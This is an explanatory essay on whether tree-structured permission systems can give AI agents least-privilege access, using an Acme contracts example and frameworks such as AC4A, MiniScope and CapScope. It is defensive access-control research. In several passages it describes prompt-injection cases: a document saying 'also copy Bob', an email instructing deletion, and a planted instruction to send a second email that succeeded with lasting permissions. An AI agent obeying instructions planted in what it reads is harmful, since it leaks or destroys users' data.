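# Whether hierarchical resource namespaces can express the permissions AI agent tasks need

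## How permissions attach to a tree of resources

Access control decides whether a user or program may read, change or run a resource. This requires naming the resources, and most systems arrange the names as a tree, such as folders inside folders on a disk, the segments of a web address, or projects inside the folders of a cloud account. To give somebody access, an administrator attaches a permission at a place in the tree. This arrangement dates from the 1960s and suits an office where each department keeps its own files and mostly uses only those.

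Tree-based permissions suit AI agents less well. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools to open files, query services and send messages. One goal often requires access to a few items from many branches of the tree, for a few minutes. Some engineers hold that a well-designed tree can express this need. Others would build a separate tree for each task, decide access by the properties of files and users or by stored relationships between them, or grant whole operations with their arguments fixed. Judging between these views requires knowing what a grant on a tree does, which varies between systems more than their similar-looking folders suggest.

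### Basic terms

A resource is anything the system protects, such as a file, an invoice or a virtual machine. The *resource namespace* is the naming scheme the system uses to identify its resources. In a *hierarchical namespace*, or tree, every resource has exactly one parent, so each name is a path down from a single root. *A General-Purpose File System For Secondary Storage* (Daley and Neumann, 1965) describes such a tree for Multics, an early time-sharing system at MIT.

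A *principal* is an entity that holds permissions. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, which describes the system as of summer 1973, used the word for the person responsible for what a running program does. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) widened it to any entity that receives authorizations. Under the wider definition, a user, a program, an agent or a single task can be a principal. The choice matters because an agent that runs under an employee's name has all of that employee's permissions.

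A permission is a form of access, such as reading or writing. A *grant* gives a principal one or more permissions on a node of the tree. A grant that also covers everything beneath that node is a *subtree grant*.

The standard for judging grants is *least privilege*. In Saltzer's wording, every program and privileged user should work with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Saltzer argued that this limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An *over-grant* is permission that a principal holds but the job does not need, and an *under-grant* is permission that the job needs but the principal lacks. A principal can have both at once. For example, a program that has to email a single invoice may be able to read every invoice but not send mail.

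People notice under-grants sooner than over-grants. Saltzer observed that people quickly notice when a protection mechanism wrongly refuses access, but may not notice when it wrongly allows access, because routine work seldom includes attempts at improper access. An under-grant stops the job and somebody complains, while over-grants tend to accumulate because nobody complains about them.

### Directories and files

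Suppose a user on a Unix or Linux machine opens /sales/acme/renewal.pdf. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the system looks up the path one component at a time, starting at the root directory, and checks that the user has "search" permission on each directory along the way. The user therefore needs search permission on the root, /sales and /sales/acme. The system then checks the file's own permissions, which are nine bits: read, write and execute for each of the file's owner, its group and everyone else.

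Directories have the same nine bits as files, but with different meanings, which GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* lists. Read permission lets a user list the names in a directory, and write permission lets them create and remove files there. Execute permission is the search permission used in the path walk, and it lets a user reach what the directory contains. A user who can read /sales/acme but not renewal.pdf will see that the file exists but fail to open it. A user with only search permission on the directory can't list it, but can open any file whose name they know and whose own bits allow it.

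A Unix directory passes denials of access down the tree, but not grants. Closing /sales to a user blocks every file the user would reach through it, but opening it does not make those files readable. Even the denial is incomplete, because a Unix file may have several names. Ritchie and Thompson (1978), in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, explained that the same file can appear in several directories and that all its names have equal status; only the directories must form a rooted tree. A user shut out of /sales can therefore still reach a file there through a second name in an open directory.

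The older way to share a whole folder is to copy permissions. In Multics, every object had its own access control list, which listed principals and the kinds of access each one had. An entry could contain wildcards, so `*.Inventory.* rw` gave every member of the Inventory project the right to read and write. Each directory also had an "initial" list, which the system copied onto every new object created there. Linux has much the same feature today, called default access control lists. According to the Linux manual's *acl(5)*, the program creating a file can also request fewer permissions than the default list would give.

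A new file receives a copy of its directory's default list when it is created, so if an administrator later changes the default, existing files keep their old permissions. Daley and Neumann had foreseen commands that would update existing files by rewriting the lists of all the entries below a directory at once. Neither the default list nor these commands create a standing rule that read access to a directory grants read access to everything below it.

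The designers of Multics considered and rejected standing rules, such as one allowing Jones to read everything below a given node. In Saltzer's example of the problem, an administrator removes a read-only rule high in the tree, and a forgotten entry lower down that also permits writing takes effect. An earlier version of Multics had used one live permission list for all the objects in a directory, and Saltzer reported that it led to "frequent mistakes and confusion". His report is based on actual use, but it is one designer's account of one system and gives no counts.

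In Multics, the power to change permissions did pass down the tree, because anyone who could modify a directory could also modify the access control lists of the objects in it, including subdirectories. An administrator near the root who had no right to read a file could therefore gain it by changing the access control lists along the path to the file. Saltzer conceded that this seemed like an inordinate amount of power, but argued that it made explicit a line of authority that already existed in the organisation.

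### Paths on the web

Many web services follow a style called REST, in which each resource has its own address and a few standard methods act on it, such as GET to read it and DELETE to remove it. The address /customers/17/invoices/4 names invoice 4 of customer 17 and looks like a file path.

*URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee et al., 2005), the standard for web addresses, describes an address as a means of identifying a resource. The code of the service, or of a gateway in front of it, determines whether a right to GET /customers/17 extends to the invoices below it. A natural rule is that a grant on a path covers every path that begins with it. This rule has to compare whole segments, because comparing characters would let a grant on /customers/17 also cover /customers/170. The programmer could instead check every invoice separately. If the service also offers the same invoice at /invoices/4,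 a rule about /customers/17 has no effect on that address.

Web logins have a convention that resembles inheritance, but it only determines where a browser resends a password. In a post on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Hoehrmann quoted an older specification under which a browser should assume that a login covers all paths "at or deeper than" the one where the user gave it. The server still decides what the user may read at those paths.

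### Cloud hierarchies

Cloud providers built in the standing rule that Multics left out. In Google Cloud the root is an organisation, which contains folders; folders contain projects or further folders; and projects contain the resources proper, such as storage buckets and virtual machines. An administrator can attach an "allow policy" at any of these levels. The policy assigns roles, which are bundles of permissions, to principals. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* defines the policy in force at a resource as the union of the resource's own policy and the one it inherits from its parent. If A(r) stands for the grants attached at node r and E(r) for the grants in force there, then

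E(r) = A(r) ∪ E(parent of r),

with E equal to A at the root. Applied repeatedly, the formula collects every grant on the way up from the resource to the organisation.

Google Cloud gives the example of a project, project_1, that contains a message topic, topic_a. An administrator grants Kalani the Editor role on the project and Nur the Publisher role on the topic. Both grants apply to topic_a. Giving Kalani the weaker Viewer role on topic_a would change nothing, because Editor already includes it. An allow policy lower in the tree also cannot remove access granted higher up, so someone who can administer a project's virtual machines can administer each of them, whatever the allow policy on the individual machine. To make exceptions, administrators must use separate deny policies, which are inherited down the same tree, or the tags and conditions that Google Cloud has added to it.

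The union rule avoids the problem that worried Saltzer. Adding an allow grant can only widen access and removing one can only narrow it, so a removal high in the tree never activates a forgotten grant below. That grant was already in effect, and it stays in effect after the removal. This creates a smaller problem, because an administrator who removes Kalani's role on the project may overlook a role that Kalani still holds on a single topic.

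### Why trees spread

The most obvious advantage of attaching permissions to a tree is that it takes fewer grants. In an example from Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, a company can make a department head the full owner of all the department's cloud resources with one grant on a folder, instead of configuring each project.

The same grant also covers resources created later, such as a virtual machine that somebody adds tomorrow. Multics and Linux achieve part of this by copying a list when an object is created, but in a cloud hierarchy later changes to the grant also apply to existing resources. This inheritance can expose data unintentionally. In another Google Cloud example, a data specialist receives a role on a project that allows reading and deleting any object in any bucket there. A colleague who later puts a confidential file into a new bucket in that project shares it with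 the specialist, perhaps without knowing it.

In a tree with inheritance, it is also easy to tell what a grant covers, since a grant on /sales applies to everything below it. Finding out who can open a particular file is harder, because the relevant grants are spread across all its ancestors. In Google Cloud, getting the full answer requires permission to view the policies of the project, every folder above it and the organisation. Multics kept the names of permitted users on each object's own list, and Saltzer considered it a defect of CTSS, an earlier MIT system, that the same audit meant searching every directory. But even the Multics list left out people with permissions higher in the tree who could add themselves to it.

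Google Cloud recommends that a company's resource hierarchy mirror its organisation chart. It also recommends granting roles at the smallest scope needed and, for a user who works across several projects, granting the role on the folder that contains them. The last two recommendations agree when the user needs every project in the folder, but conflict when the user needs only three out of thirty. A tree records one way of dividing the company, and it simplifies grants only for work that follows that division.

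### What is different about an agent

Applications that act for a user on the web often get their permissions through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. The user approves one or more *OAuth scopes*, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". A scope usually specifies an action and a kind of data but no particular place in a tree, so it tends to work like a grant at the root of the user's account. For example, "read calendar" covers every appointment. This may be tolerable for a conventional calendar program, since its developers fixed in advance what it does with the appointments.

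Applying least privilege requires knowing which permissions a job needs, but the permissions an agent needs depend on a plan it has yet to choose. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that the agent itself selects the tool calls, their order and arguments, any further agents it brings in, and when to stop, all under authority the user gave before the plan existed.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that an agent may not discover that it needs a resource until it has examined an earlier result. They describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, but using the service discloses the records to another party. The two routes need different permissions, so there may be no single set that the task requires. Wei and Xiong go further, arguing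 that a grant that fits the hosted route exactly is still excessive because the local route doesn't need the disclosure.

The problem is not entirely new, since an employee with a key to the filing room also decides what to open. Companies have accepted this because they can train, question and dismiss employees, and they have accepted giving programs access because a developer could read the code and list its calls. They can rely much less on either safeguard with an agent. An agent may also take instructions from what it reads. Wei and Xiong give the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob". If the agent complies, only its permissions limit the harm, so excess permissions are more dangerous for an agent than for a program that ignores such sentences.

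### The Acme contracts

One example will serve throughout. A company keeps its customer files in a tree with three levels below the root:

```
/                     root
  department/         8 folders
    customer/         50 folders in each department
      file            20 files in each customer folder
```

The example tree has 8 department folders, each with 50 customer folders of 20 files. That makes 8,000 files, with paths such as /sales/acme/renewal.pdf. In every customer folder, 2 of the 20 files are signed contracts, stored alongside the other 18. Several departments have a folder for the customer Acme.

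An *agent task* is one goal given to an AI agent, together with the reads, writes and other calls needed to reach it. In this case, a manager asks an agent to read the signed Acme contracts in five of the departments and email one summary to Acme's account manager, the employee who looks after that customer. The agent must read ten files, two from each of five folders, and send one message.

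## The case that a well-designed tree is enough

A defender of permission trees can argue that a tree with the right nodes could give an agent just the branches its task needs. People often complain that permissions on a tree are coarse, because an agent that needs one appointment gets the whole calendar, but the defender can attribute this to the design of particular trees. An application could offer a tree with more levels, or a second tree that divides the same data differently.

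Sharma and Grossman (2026) turned this reply into a working framework in *AC4A* ("Access Control for Agents"). AC4A sits between an agent and the applications it uses, intercepts each access, and allows it only if the user's grants cover it. Sharma and Grossman treat the agent and its language model as untrusted, but they trust users to grant the right permissions and each application to report correctly which data a call touches.

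### Permissions on resources instead of tools

An agent can often reach the same data in several ways. It might fetch an appointment through a calendar's API or read it on the calendar's web page in a browser. A rule that covers only one tool doesn't restrict the others, so AC4A attaches permissions to the resource itself. The same permission then applies however the agent reaches it.

This approach has a drawback. *Pincer* (2026) describes a system that also authorises resources, with a second language model deciding which ones the working agent may have. The paper treats this control as coarser than checking individual tool calls, and recommends using both. A permission on a mailbox, for example, doesn't restrict what a message says.

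In AC4A, an application describes its data with a *resource type tree*. A calendar might have the type Year, with Month below it and Day below that. The types define only the levels, and a grant fills in the values. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` names all the events of June 2026. Permission on a parent always covers its children, as it does in Google Cloud but not in Unix.

A question mark matches any value. `Year(?)::Month(January)` matches January of every year, and `Directory(/)::Directory(home)::Directory(?)::File(report.txt)` matches each file called report.txt in any folder directly below /home. The wildcard selects matching items from many branches, which an ordinary subtree grant can't do, so it works as a simple attribute test.

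A permission pairs one of these names with an action. Applications choose their own actions, but Sharma and Grossman expect most to use read, write (which includes deleting) and create. No action implies another, so write permission on June doesn't let an agent read it.

An application can also define several trees over the same data. A calendar can arrange events by date or by time interval, and a wallet can arrange card transactions by year and month or by recency. `CreditCard(?)::Transaction(?)::Recent(5)` names the last five transactions across all cards, a set that changes with every purchase. Using several trees addresses the objection that a tree records only one way of dividing things. But a transaction can then have two parents, one for its month and one for its recency, so the data as a whole no longer form a strictly hierarchical namespace.

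### Checking a call

AC4A checks each call using two pieces of code from the application. One, the *permission function*, takes a call's name and arguments and returns permissions that suffice for it. For example, a request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs read permission on `Year(2024)::Month(January)`. The developer decides how precise the function is. For a request from 1 January to 15 February 2026, it could return permissions for 46 separate days or round up to two whole months.

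The second piece, `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, takes something the call needs and something the user has granted, and returns the part of the need that the grant doesn't cover. For each action the call requires, AC4A starts with the full need and subtracts the user's grants for that action one at a time. It allows the call if nothing remains for any action.

Suppose an agent asks for all events in June and July 2026, but the user has granted read permission only for June. With the months abbreviated, the check goes as follows:

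```
Need (read):    { June, July }
Granted (read): { June }

resource_difference(June, June) = { }
resource_difference(July, June) = { July }

Remaining:      { July }    so AC4A refuses the call
```

AC4A refuses the whole call, so the agent doesn't get the June events either unless it asks for them separately. The user's dashboard shows July as the missing part. If the user grants July too, a second subtraction leaves nothing and the call goes through. A single grant on `Year(2026)` would have covered both months in the first round, along with ten months the task doesn't need.

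The subtraction can be inexact as long as it errs towards refusing. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that needs permission for all games when only one game exists and the user has granted that one. Their function still refuses, because it doesn't keep track of which games exist. They write that the check stays safe as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. This isn't quite enough, because a function that always returned the empty set would meet the condition and approve every call. The function must also keep every part of the need that the grant doesn't cover:

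Need \ Have ⊆ Remaining ⊆ Need

AC4A can't verify this because it treats the values as plain text. It would accept a grant for the month of "Marchuary". That grant is harmless only because no call will ever require it. The check's security therefore depends on the application's code as much as on the tree.

### The Acme contracts in this notation

The company's files fit a tree with the types Department, Customer and File. The manager could give the agent ten grants like this one:

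```
Department(sales)::Customer(acme)::File(renewal.pdf), read
```

Granting read access to each of the ten contracts by name exactly covers the reading part of the task. But somebody has to know the file names before the agent starts, and finding the contracts may be part of the task. In Sharma and Grossman's file system example, the read action covers both listing a folder and opening its files, so an agent allowed to look for the contracts in an Acme folder can also read the other 18 files there. The application could avoid this by defining a separate "list" action.

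A wildcard grant is shorter. `Department(?)::Customer(acme)`, with the action read, covers the Acme folder in every department that has one, including departments the manager didn't ask about. It covers all 20 files in each folder.

The best solution is a second tree over the same files, arranged by customer, then kind of document, then department. Five grants of the following form would cover the ten contracts and nothing else:

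```
Customer(acme)::Kind(signed-contract)::Department(sales), read
```

The second tree doesn't require anyone to know the file names in advance, but someone has to record what kind of file each of the 8,000 is and update the record whenever a customer signs a draft. The tree also works only because its designer expected requests for signed contracts. If the manager wanted the contracts that expire this year, the application would need another level or another tree.

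For the email, the application could define a type Recipient and an action "send", and the manager could give the agent permission to send to the account manager's address. That keeps the summary from going to anyone else, but it doesn't limit the agent to one message or restrict what the message contains.

### What the case studies show

Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on two cases, each with an API-calling agent and a browser agent. For the browser agent, a configuration file links web page elements to resources and actions, and AC4A covers forbidden elements with dark boxes before the agent sees the page.

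In the simpler case, the protected resource was the history of a tic-tac-toe game. The agent needed read permission to list past games and write permission to delete them. The same tree gave finer control through the API than through the web page. Deleting game 45 through the API required write permission on that game alone, but the researchers simplified the web page's mapping so that every delete button required write permission on all games.

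The more realistic case was booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the agent from reading the calendar for June 2026 until the user granted read access to that month. It then refused requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June, because the grant covered neither. On Expedia, the agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user allowed that booking, and it needed another grant to read the credit card. The browser version enforced the same limits and hid car rental pop-ups because the user had granted access only to flights.

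Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and created the permissions by hand. Their cases show that AC4A can enforce a boundary across quite different applications once someone has defined it, but not how often agent tasks fit such boundaries, because they did not score a set of tasks. The framework's code page, reSHARMA's *AC4A*, mentions more than 100 test scenarios, but the paper reports no results for them. The chosen tasks also suit a tree well, since each step needs one month, one flight or one card.

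### Amounts and expiry dates

Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that some limits are hard to express. To let an agent check out only when the total is under $200, an application would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under $200" as separate nodes. A $150 limit would require another node. They propose adding conditions to permissions, so that a user could allow checkout below any amount they choose.

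AC4A may already be able to express limits on amounts. In its calendar example, a grant can cover any interval of time, and the application's code checks whether one interval contains another. A shop could treat amounts the same way, with a grant for the range from 0 to 200 and a function that checks whether 150 lies inside it. The code page lists booking hotels "within budget limits" as an example permission.

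With either method, the result is only partly a tree. The tree identifies the kind of thing the permission concerns, while a comparison of numbers determines whether the call goes ahead. Adding conditions doesn't weaken the claim that a tree is a good way to name and browse permissions, but the need for them shows that a resource's position in the tree can't settle access by itself.

Conditions that check each call separately also leave gaps. An agent with a 200-dollar limit could make two 150-dollar purchases, since each passes the check. Preventing this requires a running total, which the proposal does not include. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with AC4A, argues that finer permissions such as "transfer up to 500" cannot capture the amounts that tasks require.

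Another weakness is that grants in AC4A last until somebody removes them. Sharma and Grossman describe a user who grants write permission on a calendar date so that an agent can change one event. The agent could later use that permission to delete another event on that date. They suggest grants that expire after one use, but leave open who should decide when a grant expires and what should happen when grants overlap. If a user has granted access to both October and all of 2026, the agent still has access to October after the October grant expires.

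*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what expiry could achieve. The researchers constructed 12 workflows of four to seven steps and, at each step, counted the permissions that were still available after their last use. The total averaged 13 when the system granted permissions as needed but never withdrew them, and zero when permissions expired at the end of each step. In a small test with a language model and a simulated mailbox, a planted instruction to send a second email succeeded in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with expiring ones. These are best-case figures, because the researchers had specified in advance what every step needed. A real system would have to work out when the agent had finished with a permission.

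Expiry is a smaller concession than conditions on amounts, because it changes how long a grant lasts while the tree still determines what the grant covers.

### Choosing permissions from existing scopes

AC4A enforces permissions but doesn't specify which ones a task should have. It can use a language model to propose grants, and in a mode called "YOLO" it applies them without the user's approval. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode provides no security beyond a log of what happened.

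*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes a permission hierarchy from the lists many services already publish of which OAuth scopes authorise each API method. Scope B belongs above scope A if it allows every method that A allows, and some others. The parent of a scope is the smallest scope above it.

When the user makes a request, the agent first submits a plan of its calls. MiniScope then has to find the least permissive set of scopes that authorises them all. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more access than necessary, because many methods have several possible scopes, including 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. Suppose an agent needs to read and label emails. One scope allows reading and two other methods, another allows labelling and two different methods, and a third allows reading, labelling and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each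 call gives the agent six methods, while the third scope alone gives it four.

MiniScope handles this as an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the system selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope authorises each planned call. Zhu and colleagues based the cost on the number of methods a scope allows, though developers can substitute another measure.

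If each scope's weight is the number of methods it allows, adding the weights counts shared methods twice and can lead to the wrong choice. For example, two scopes might each allow a different needed method and the same three extra ones. Together they allow five methods, but their weights add up to eight. A broader scope that allows those five and one more has a weight of six, so the program selects it even though it gives the agent more access. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, also notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

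MiniScope differs from AC4A in a more basic way, because it orders scopes by the methods they allow and not by the resources those methods can reach. In Google Calendar, it places the scope for reading events in general below the scope for reading only the events a user owns, because the narrower scope allows more methods. The scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events allow the same methods, so the hierarchy can merge them into one node, although they expose very different information. If the company kept its 8,000 files in a service with a single scope for reading files, MiniScope would have to request that scope, and an agent looking for ten contracts could read every file.

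Zhu and colleagues mention that a system could examine the arguments of each call and limit the agent to a particular Slack channel or recipient. They left this as an option because they feared users would tire of detailed requests and approve everything.

#### What the tests found

The researchers tested MiniScope on ten applications. Four handle email and calendars (Gmail, Outlook and their calendars), three store files (Dropbox, Google Drive and Google Storage), and the others are Slack, Zoom and Notion. Each had between 32 and 247 methods. The hierarchies for Gmail and Google Calendar were five levels deep, but several popular services had almost no hierarchy. Dropbox's 13 scopes formed a flat list, and most of Slack's 84 scopes had nothing above or below them.

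A language model wrote the test requests, because public records of real ones are scarce. MiniScope added between 1 and 6 percent to the running time, not counting the time users take to answer prompts. For requests involving several applications, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When the researchers had GPT-5 choose the scopes instead, it took 20.50 seconds and cost about 6 cents more per request.

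The MiniScope paper also compares the system's choices with those of five language models. The three commercial models matched MiniScope's answer for 70 to 83 percent of requests, and the two open models for 20 to 34 percent. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed only 3 to 12 percent more methods than MiniScope's, while in the weakest result, the open model Qwen3-30B allowed more than twice as many. These figures measure agreement with MiniScope's own formula for choosing permissions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would choose.

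Among the connectors examined that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, six requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting emails, although the connector advertised only reading. Better use of the existing scopes would have removed this excess access without a new permission system.

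MiniScope prompts the user to approve any new scope once, for the session, or permanently. This can stop some attacks. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent's revised plan then needs full access to Gmail, so the user sees a request and can refuse it. If the agent already has that access, no request appears.

To estimate the burden on users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail use. Between 18 and 60 percent of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user played by a language model received about a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each method separately. The user sees fewer prompts because each approval covers a group of methods, but that group may include methods the task does not need.

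### Keeping the mapping correct

Both systems depend on a mapping from calls to permissions that somebody has to maintain. Sharma and Grossman consider this AC4A's most significant practical limitation. If the permission function requires access only to January for a call that also reads into February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error.

Such errors are easy to make. The sample calendar permission function in the AC4A paper appears to stop at the first level where the start and end of a request differ, and to return only the starting value. For a request covering June and July, it would then report that only June is needed. In the worked example above, AC4A would have found no missing permission and let the agent read July.

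Configurations for web pages are harder to maintain than those for APIs. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but a site redesign could break it at any time. AC4A shows the agent any page element that matches no entry in the configuration, because headings and menus seldom need protection. If a redesign changes a protected element so that it no longer matches its entry, the agent may see that element without permission. For APIs, the developer can choose the safer default of requiring broad permission for any call missing from the mapping.

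A correct mapping can also reveal information beyond what the agent is permitted to read. If an agent may read this week's events and one of them repeats weekly, the agent learns something about next week. Sharma and Grossman consider it debatable whether this is a flaw in the application's permission function.

Adding a new type to a tree creates a subtler problem. If a calendar's developers add working hours below Day, existing grants on days automatically cover them. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage, since old permissions keep working. But users who had already granted access to days never considered whether the agent should see their working hours.

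Android's history suggests that mapping calls to permissions can take many attempts. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) surveys a series of tools built to do this. An early one ran automated tests on Android 2.2 but could not handle calls that programs make indirectly through reflection. A later tool, PScout, analysed the code and produced too many mappings. Its successor, Axplorer, improved on it by accounting for the system's internal structure. The developers of another tool, DPSpec, reported still better accuracy but published neither the code nor the resulting map.

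Language models could do some of this work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label tools by what they do, such as read, send or delete, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model matched the full set of human labels for 69 percent and the main action for 90 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the results may be better on ordinary ones. But AC4A requires more than a label for each tool, because its permission function has to identify the particular month, file or card that each call will touch.

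MiniScope's mapping is easier to maintain because the services publish most of it, and the researchers only had to match the agent's tool names to the documented API methods. It is also easier because it ignores individual resources, so it cannot separate the Acme contracts from the other files. AC4A can, but only if the company labels the documents and the developer writes code that identifies the right ones for every call.

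## The case for giving each task its own tree

AC4A and MiniScope both limit how much of a shared set of resources an agent may use. Another approach leaves the shared tree alone and builds a small private tree for each task. The Acme job is awkward because the ten contracts sit in five departments' branches, but the agent doesn't have to see those branches. If somebody builds a tree that contains only the ten contracts, one read grant on its root gives the agent exactly the access it needs to read them. On this view, a tree can serve work that crosses departments, as long as every program doesn't have to share the same one.

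### Private name spaces in Plan 9

Bell Labs built the Plan 9 operating system around private trees. In *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9*, Pike, Presotto and colleagues (1992) explain that each process, or running program, can assemble its own *name space*, a single tree of file names. It does this mainly with two calls, `bind` and `mount`. `bind` makes a file or directory that the process can already see appear at another place as well. `mount` attaches a tree of files that another service supplies. A process that starts a second process can share its name space with it or give it a copy. If it gives a copy, each process can change its own name space without affecting the other's.

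Almost everything in Plan 9 looks like a file, so a name space covers the mouse, the screen, network connections and running processes as well as documents. Programs in different windows all read the keyboard from /dev/cons, but the window system gives each window its own file under that name. The `import` command attaches part of another machine's tree, so a user could write to a floppy disk in a distant PC by copying a file.

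Pike and colleagues present all this mainly as a convenient way to combine resources from many machines, and say little about restricting programs. They also point out that Plan 9 has no global name space, but its private name spaces "must adhere to global conventions" for programs to work. For example, a program that looks for its tools in /bin will fail in a tree that has no /bin.

### The Acme contracts under /task

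For the manager's request, the private tree could look like this, with the original location of each file on the right:

```
/task
  sales/
    renewal.pdf      /sales/acme/renewal.pdf     read-only
    services.pdf     /sales/acme/services.pdf    read-only
  legal/
    ...              two contracts               read-only
  (three more departments, two contracts each)
  out/
    summary.txt      new file                    writable
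```

In Plan 9, one call attaches each contract:

```
bind("/sales/acme/renewal.pdf", "/task/sales/renewal.pdf", REPLACE)
```

The agent then starts in a name space that holds /task and the programs it runs. The company's other 7,990 files have no paths in that name space, so the agent can't request them. This tree needs a list of ten files, while the alternative tree in AC4A's notation needed labels on all 8,000.

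The email is harder because sending a message isn't a file operation. Following Plan 9's approach, the tree could include a file called /task/mail/account-manager, backed by a small program that sends whatever the agent writes there to the account manager's address only. The program could also stop after one message, a limit that AC4A's grant on a recipient does not impose. But the program's code would enforce that limit, and the tree would only provide a name for it.

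### From chroot to agent workspaces

Unix systems have long been able to show a process a smaller tree with the `chroot` call, which changes the process's root directory so that paths beginning with / start from a chosen folder. According to the Linux manual's *chroot(2)*, this is all the call does, and it isn't meant for security. `chroot` also can't gather files from several places, because the new root is a single existing folder.

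Linux has had mount namespaces since version 2.4.19, and they come much closer to Plan 9. Processes in different mount namespaces see different trees. According to the Linux manual's *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of the old one's list of attached file systems, and later changes to one list don't normally affect the other. An administrator can attach a folder as read-only, and a process in a less privileged namespace can't make it writable.

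The separation proved "too great" in some cases. For example, when somebody inserted an optical disc, an administrator had to attach it separately in every namespace. Linux 2.6.15 therefore added a way to pass such changes between namespaces.

Current coding agents mostly use a cruder boundary, the project folder in which the user starts them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the rules in six of them. By default, when an agent's built-in file tools tried to reach a file outside the project, Cursor allowed access, Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user, Codex asked before reading and refused to write, and Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refused altogether. Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default but could fall back to running them without it, three others offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none.

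A project folder is easy to explain as a permission boundary, but it is in effect a subtree grant on a folder that the user chose for other reasons, so an agent that has to fix one function still gets the whole project. Some systems set narrower boundaries. *WeaveMX* (2026), a system in which several agents produce media files, gives each worker agent its own directory and attaches only the input files listed in the worker's definition. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and tools, runs every task in a fresh container, where the agent can reach only the host files that the researchers have mounted.

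Even a tight boundary around files doesn't cover the model's *context*, the text it works from. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the agents it examined keep the results of successive tool calls in one shared context and have no deliberate policy for isolating them. If an agent finishes the Acme summary and starts another job in the same session, the contracts may still be in its context after /task is gone. Each task therefore needs a fresh context as well as a private tree.

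### When names and files come apart

A private tree still identifies files by path, so it can have the same problem as Unix files with two names or invoices with two web addresses. Private trees reduce this problem because the agent can use only the names that somebody has attached. But attaching all of /sales/acme still brings in every file with a name there, including a legal memo whose other name is in a restricted folder.

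The same path can also later refer to a different file. Suppose the manager approves access to /sales/acme/renewal.pdf on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague saves an unsigned draft under that name. A rule about the path now covers the draft.

When a folder's grants apply to everything beneath it, moving a file can change who may read it, even if nobody edits a permission. Moving a salary list into /sales/acme exposes it to everyone with read access to that folder, just as creating it there would. Moving a contract from /sales/acme to /sales/archive can take access away.

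Operating systems have another way to refer to a file. When a program opens one, the system checks the program's permissions and returns a *handle*, a reference to the open file itself. Later reads go through the handle without looking up the path again. The two behave differently when names change:

| Event | Rule about the path | Handle to the file |
|---|---|---|
| The file has a second name elsewhere | Covers only the name in the rule, unless the system connects the two | Refers to the file whatever its names |
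| A colleague moves the file | Agent loses access, unless the rule also covers the new place | Agent keeps access |
| A colleague puts another file at the old path | Agent can open the new file | Agent still reads the old file |

Handles are better for keeping access tied to what somebody approved, but that isn't always what the person wanted. A handle is right if the manager meant "the document I looked at", but if they meant "our current renewal contract" and a colleague has since replaced it with a corrected version, the agent will summarise the old version.

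Linux partly combines the two. Landlock, the mechanism behind the sandboxes in Codex and Cursor, stores each rule with a reference to a file or folder in the kernel, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM*. It checks access when a program opens a file and ties the resulting rights to the file handle. The documentation notes that when a folder is mounted at a second path, an administrator can set a rule through either path, because both lead to the same files. Folder rules still depend on a file's location, because Landlock applies the rules it finds along the file's path.

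Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called ZTAC, which identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it. When the operation runs, ZTAC checks that it reaches the same object.

### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested how much it helps to divide permissions within a task. Their system, CapScope, uses paths rather than handles. They argue that an agent shouldn't be able to change a file just because it can name it. CapScope keeps the permissions in a table outside the model's context, where the model can't read or edit them.

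In CapScope, a language model is given the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need before any agent opens a file. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit on the task's permissions. A coordinating agent then assigns work to other agents, each of which gets a subset of the permissions within that limit. A permission allows reading or writing below a given path, or running commands that start with a given prefix. CapScope converts each path to a standard form before comparing it with a rule, so different spellings of one location are treated the same, but the rule still refers to a location.

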